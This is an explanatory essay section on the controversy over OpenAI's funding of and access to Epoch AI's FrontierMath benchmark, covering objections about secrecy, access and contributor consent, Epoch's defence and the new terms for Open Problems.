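After the May symposium, Scientific American reported a worry that people would trust o4-mini's confident answers too much, but no objection to OpenAI's role. Ken Ono, the mathematician it quoted most, was also a freelance consultant for Epoch. Asok came closer to objecting in July, when he wrote in a footnote that many mathematicians "justifiably have concerns about legitimizing corporate technological endeavors", and in another that companies could use mathematicians' praise to avoid scrutiny. These are reasons not to take part at all, whatever the terms. Asok also noted that the attendees had expressed a specific interest in AI, so their lack of protest is weak evidence of what other mathematicians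 thought.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) gives the harshest later verdict on the 2024 deal. It describes the secret partnership and the verbal agreement on training, and concludes that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". Epoch did not keep OpenAI's part in Tier 4 secret, but it has not announced a written ban on training, so the complaint about training may still apply.

### Objections to the secrecy

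Some of the January critics did not object to the deal itself. One LessWrong commenter objected only to the concealment, not to OpenAI's funding or its access to the solutions. This commenter had assumed that the test was private and expected people to stop trusting Epoch. Another saw no problem with a safety organisation taking an AI company's money, as long as it did not deny doing so.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Epoch's first deal with OpenAI as a failure of independence and asks for "clearer disclosure of funding and institutional ties". Epoch largely met this request with Tier 4 by disclosing OpenAI's funding and data access, but it did not disclose how much OpenAI paid or publish the contract.

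Other commenters wanted more than a promise. One asked Besiroglu whether Epoch would make a legally binding statement. Another suggested that outsiders routinely ask Epoch whether it had any undisclosed funder, and that it answer yes, no or "can't reply". If Epoch were bound by a secrecy clause, it would have to decline to answer, which would reveal the clause. Epoch's commitment on its *Funders* page is only a statement of policy, and an outsider could not easily tell if Epoch had broken it.

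Two publications also misunderstood the disclosure. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models, reports that Epoch and OpenAI stressed that the benchmark relies on a withheld subset, but Epoch's headline scores also count the problems that OpenAI has. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* dates the disclosure of OpenAI's access to the day of the o3 announcement, when Epoch had disclosed only the company's support. The first mistake matters more because it makes the scores look better protected than they are.

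### Objections to OpenAI's access

Another LessWrong commenter considered the undisclosed funding "relatively minor". The commenter objected more to Epoch presenting FrontierMath as a test that no company could use for hill climbing, when OpenAI, unlike its competitors, could.

Critics thought OpenAI gained most from repeatedly testing its models during development, and a promise not to train on the problems does not prevent that. Epoch AI told applicants on the symposium website that OpenAI had access "for evaluations". This confirmed the use these critics objected to, so it did not reassure them.

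meemi suspected that OpenAI wanted the problems for this purpose. McAleese, the OpenAI researcher, had called hard, uncontaminated benchmarks "incredibly valuable". meemi reasoned that the publicity would be worth about the same whoever owned the problems, so the value of owning them probably lay in guiding future models. The argument is suggestive, but OpenAI might also have wanted to measure its models without waiting for Epoch. meemi accepted that, if McAleese's denial about o1 and o3 was true, it had been wrong to spread a rumour that OpenAI was already using the problems this way.

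Rute, an AI researcher who declared his own conflicts of interest, thought people were being "way too hard" on Epoch. In the discussion that he and Ericson began, he asked why anyone should suddenly distrust OpenAI over FrontierMath after trusting it and Google for years not to train on other tests. But many of those tests were public, so every developer had the same chance to cheat, whereas only OpenAI has the shared FrontierMath problems. Rute was also reassured by a held-out set that OpenAI had "never seen". He was wrong about the first set, because OpenAI was to receive all of its problem statements, but his description fits the terms for the 20 withheld Tier 4 problems.

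The same change meets the main objection of Romer, who had called the earlier held-out set a sham. He also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently, but Epoch later did. In early 2025 a LessWrong user noted that Epoch did not seem to have published results for the problems it kept from OpenAI. Epoch has since published such results on Tier 4 for three OpenAI models.

Romer argued more broadly that, because of their incentives, technology companies can profit from a lie that lasts just long enough to secure an unbeatable lead, whereas a scientist caught lying loses a career. If he is right, a signed promise from OpenAI would add little, and the held-out problems are valuable because they give Epoch a partial check that does not depend on the company's honesty.

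Some mathematicians preferred tests that gave no developer advance access. Joseph Myers, in the same discussion as Rute, favoured running models offline on problems that are used only once and never given to the companies. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) tried something similar. The eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for about a week while anyone could try them. They took no funding for the project, and none of them worked for or advised an AI company during it.

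Abouzaid and colleagues did not criticise Epoch. They mentioned that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had some of the problems and solutions, but did not say who owned them. They also noted that answers a program can mark are suitable for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and is rewarded for success. Their own method has drawbacks, because experts must read every proof and nobody can reuse the questions to compare next year's models with this year's. It also left some risk of leaks, since the mathematicians had tried their questions on commercial models. By their account, Google keeps such data for three days and OpenAI for 30.

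### Objections about consent

meemi called it "definitely true" that some of the roughly 100 mathematicians behind the first problems would have refused had they known that an AI company was the sponsor. According to another LessWrong commenter, some probably thought they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous AI, when they were giving OpenAI a new number to optimise. meemi added that people often accept lower pay from a nonprofit that lives on donations than they would for work commissioned by OpenAI.

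Critics disagreed about whether Epoch had kept the mathematicians uninformed on purpose. One suspected that Epoch didn't tell them because it knew how they might react. meemi thought poor coordination was also possible, since the staff who recruited mathematicians may not have attended the meetings with OpenAI.

Disclosure can solve this problem if it comes early enough. A mathematician who read the notice on the symposium website could decline to work for OpenAI or ask for more money. Scientific American also reported that Tier 4 paid $7,500 per problem, while Epoch's job advertisements for the first set had offered $300 to $1,000, though the Tier 4 problems were harder to write.

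The information came too late for contributors to the first problem set. OpenAI already had most of the solutions by the time Epoch AI published its January statement. In that statement, Epoch AI said it was contacting the contributors individually to address their concerns, but it did not say whether they could withdraw their problems.

The authors' consent also does not settle the dispute about access. Someone who fears that FrontierMath speeds up dangerous AI development has the same reason to worry even if the authors knew who was paying.

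### Epoch's defence

Epoch AI argued that a benchmark of this size needs a lot of money, and that industry sponsors make it "more impactful for the AI field". It does not deny that its work may help AI companies. On its *Funders* page, it lists its OpenAI partnership among several projects that may advance AI, and says it takes on such work because the main purpose is to improve public understanding. As an organisation, it is neutral on whether AI progress is good.

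Epoch and the critics of OpenAI's access disagree mainly about whether better public information is worth some acceleration of AI development. One LessWrong commenter guessed that it was, partly because they thought the speed of the final stages mattered more than when they began. The critic they were answering gave that view less than a 15% chance of being right.

Epoch's best evidence of independence is that it has published results for OpenAI's competitors, as its contract for the first problem set allowed. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a test of a Google system that solved 23 of the 48 private problems, a record at the time. Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and Google's developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. The score is not directly comparable with earlier ones because the system did not run on Epoch's usual software,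 which limits how much text a model may generate. Still, if OpenAI had controlled the results, it probably would not have let Google take its record.

Google DeepMind is a client too, and Epoch AI lists this evaluation among its 2026 work for the company. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, reasoning that any gains would give it more money when its work matters most. Both facts give Epoch a financial interest in the industry it measures, though neither shows that it has adjusted a score.

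In January 2025 one LessWrong commenter, who had known Sevilla for about ten years, was confident that he meant well. Another replied that people who mean well can still give in to incentives, and that the solution was better incentives. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes changing the incentives by having governments fund AI testing institutes, modelled on bodies such as NIST, the US standards agency, and protect them by law from the companies they evaluate. Disclosure could not bring Tier 4 up to that standard, because one of the companies being tested paid for it.

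### New terms for Open Problems

Epoch chose a different arrangement for FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. It released a pilot of 14 problems in January 2026 and had expanded the set to 50 by the end of July. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported the work, and Epoch is the sole owner. Anyone can read the problems, and a sponsor could not receive the solutions because none were known.

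Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers, the programs that check proposed solutions. When it launched the pilot, it promised to grant access "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity". If a verifier accepts a solution, the buyer must tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed the problem, and receives joint publication rights with them. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the proceeds help cover the cost of the benchmark, most of which goes to mathematicians.

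These terms end OpenAI's ownership and its guaranteed exclusivity. Epoch AI states on the benchmark's main page that OpenAI is still the only buyer, but does not give the price. As a buyer, OpenAI can check large numbers of attempts automatically, so the worry about hill climbing remains.

The advantage is probably smaller than on Tier 4. Some verifiers do little more than check whether whole numbers satisfy an equation, and a competitor could easily write its own. Competitors have also succeeded without access. In August 2026 an Anthropic researcher reported a solution to one of the problems, which asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The researcher credited three people and Claude, Anthropic's model.
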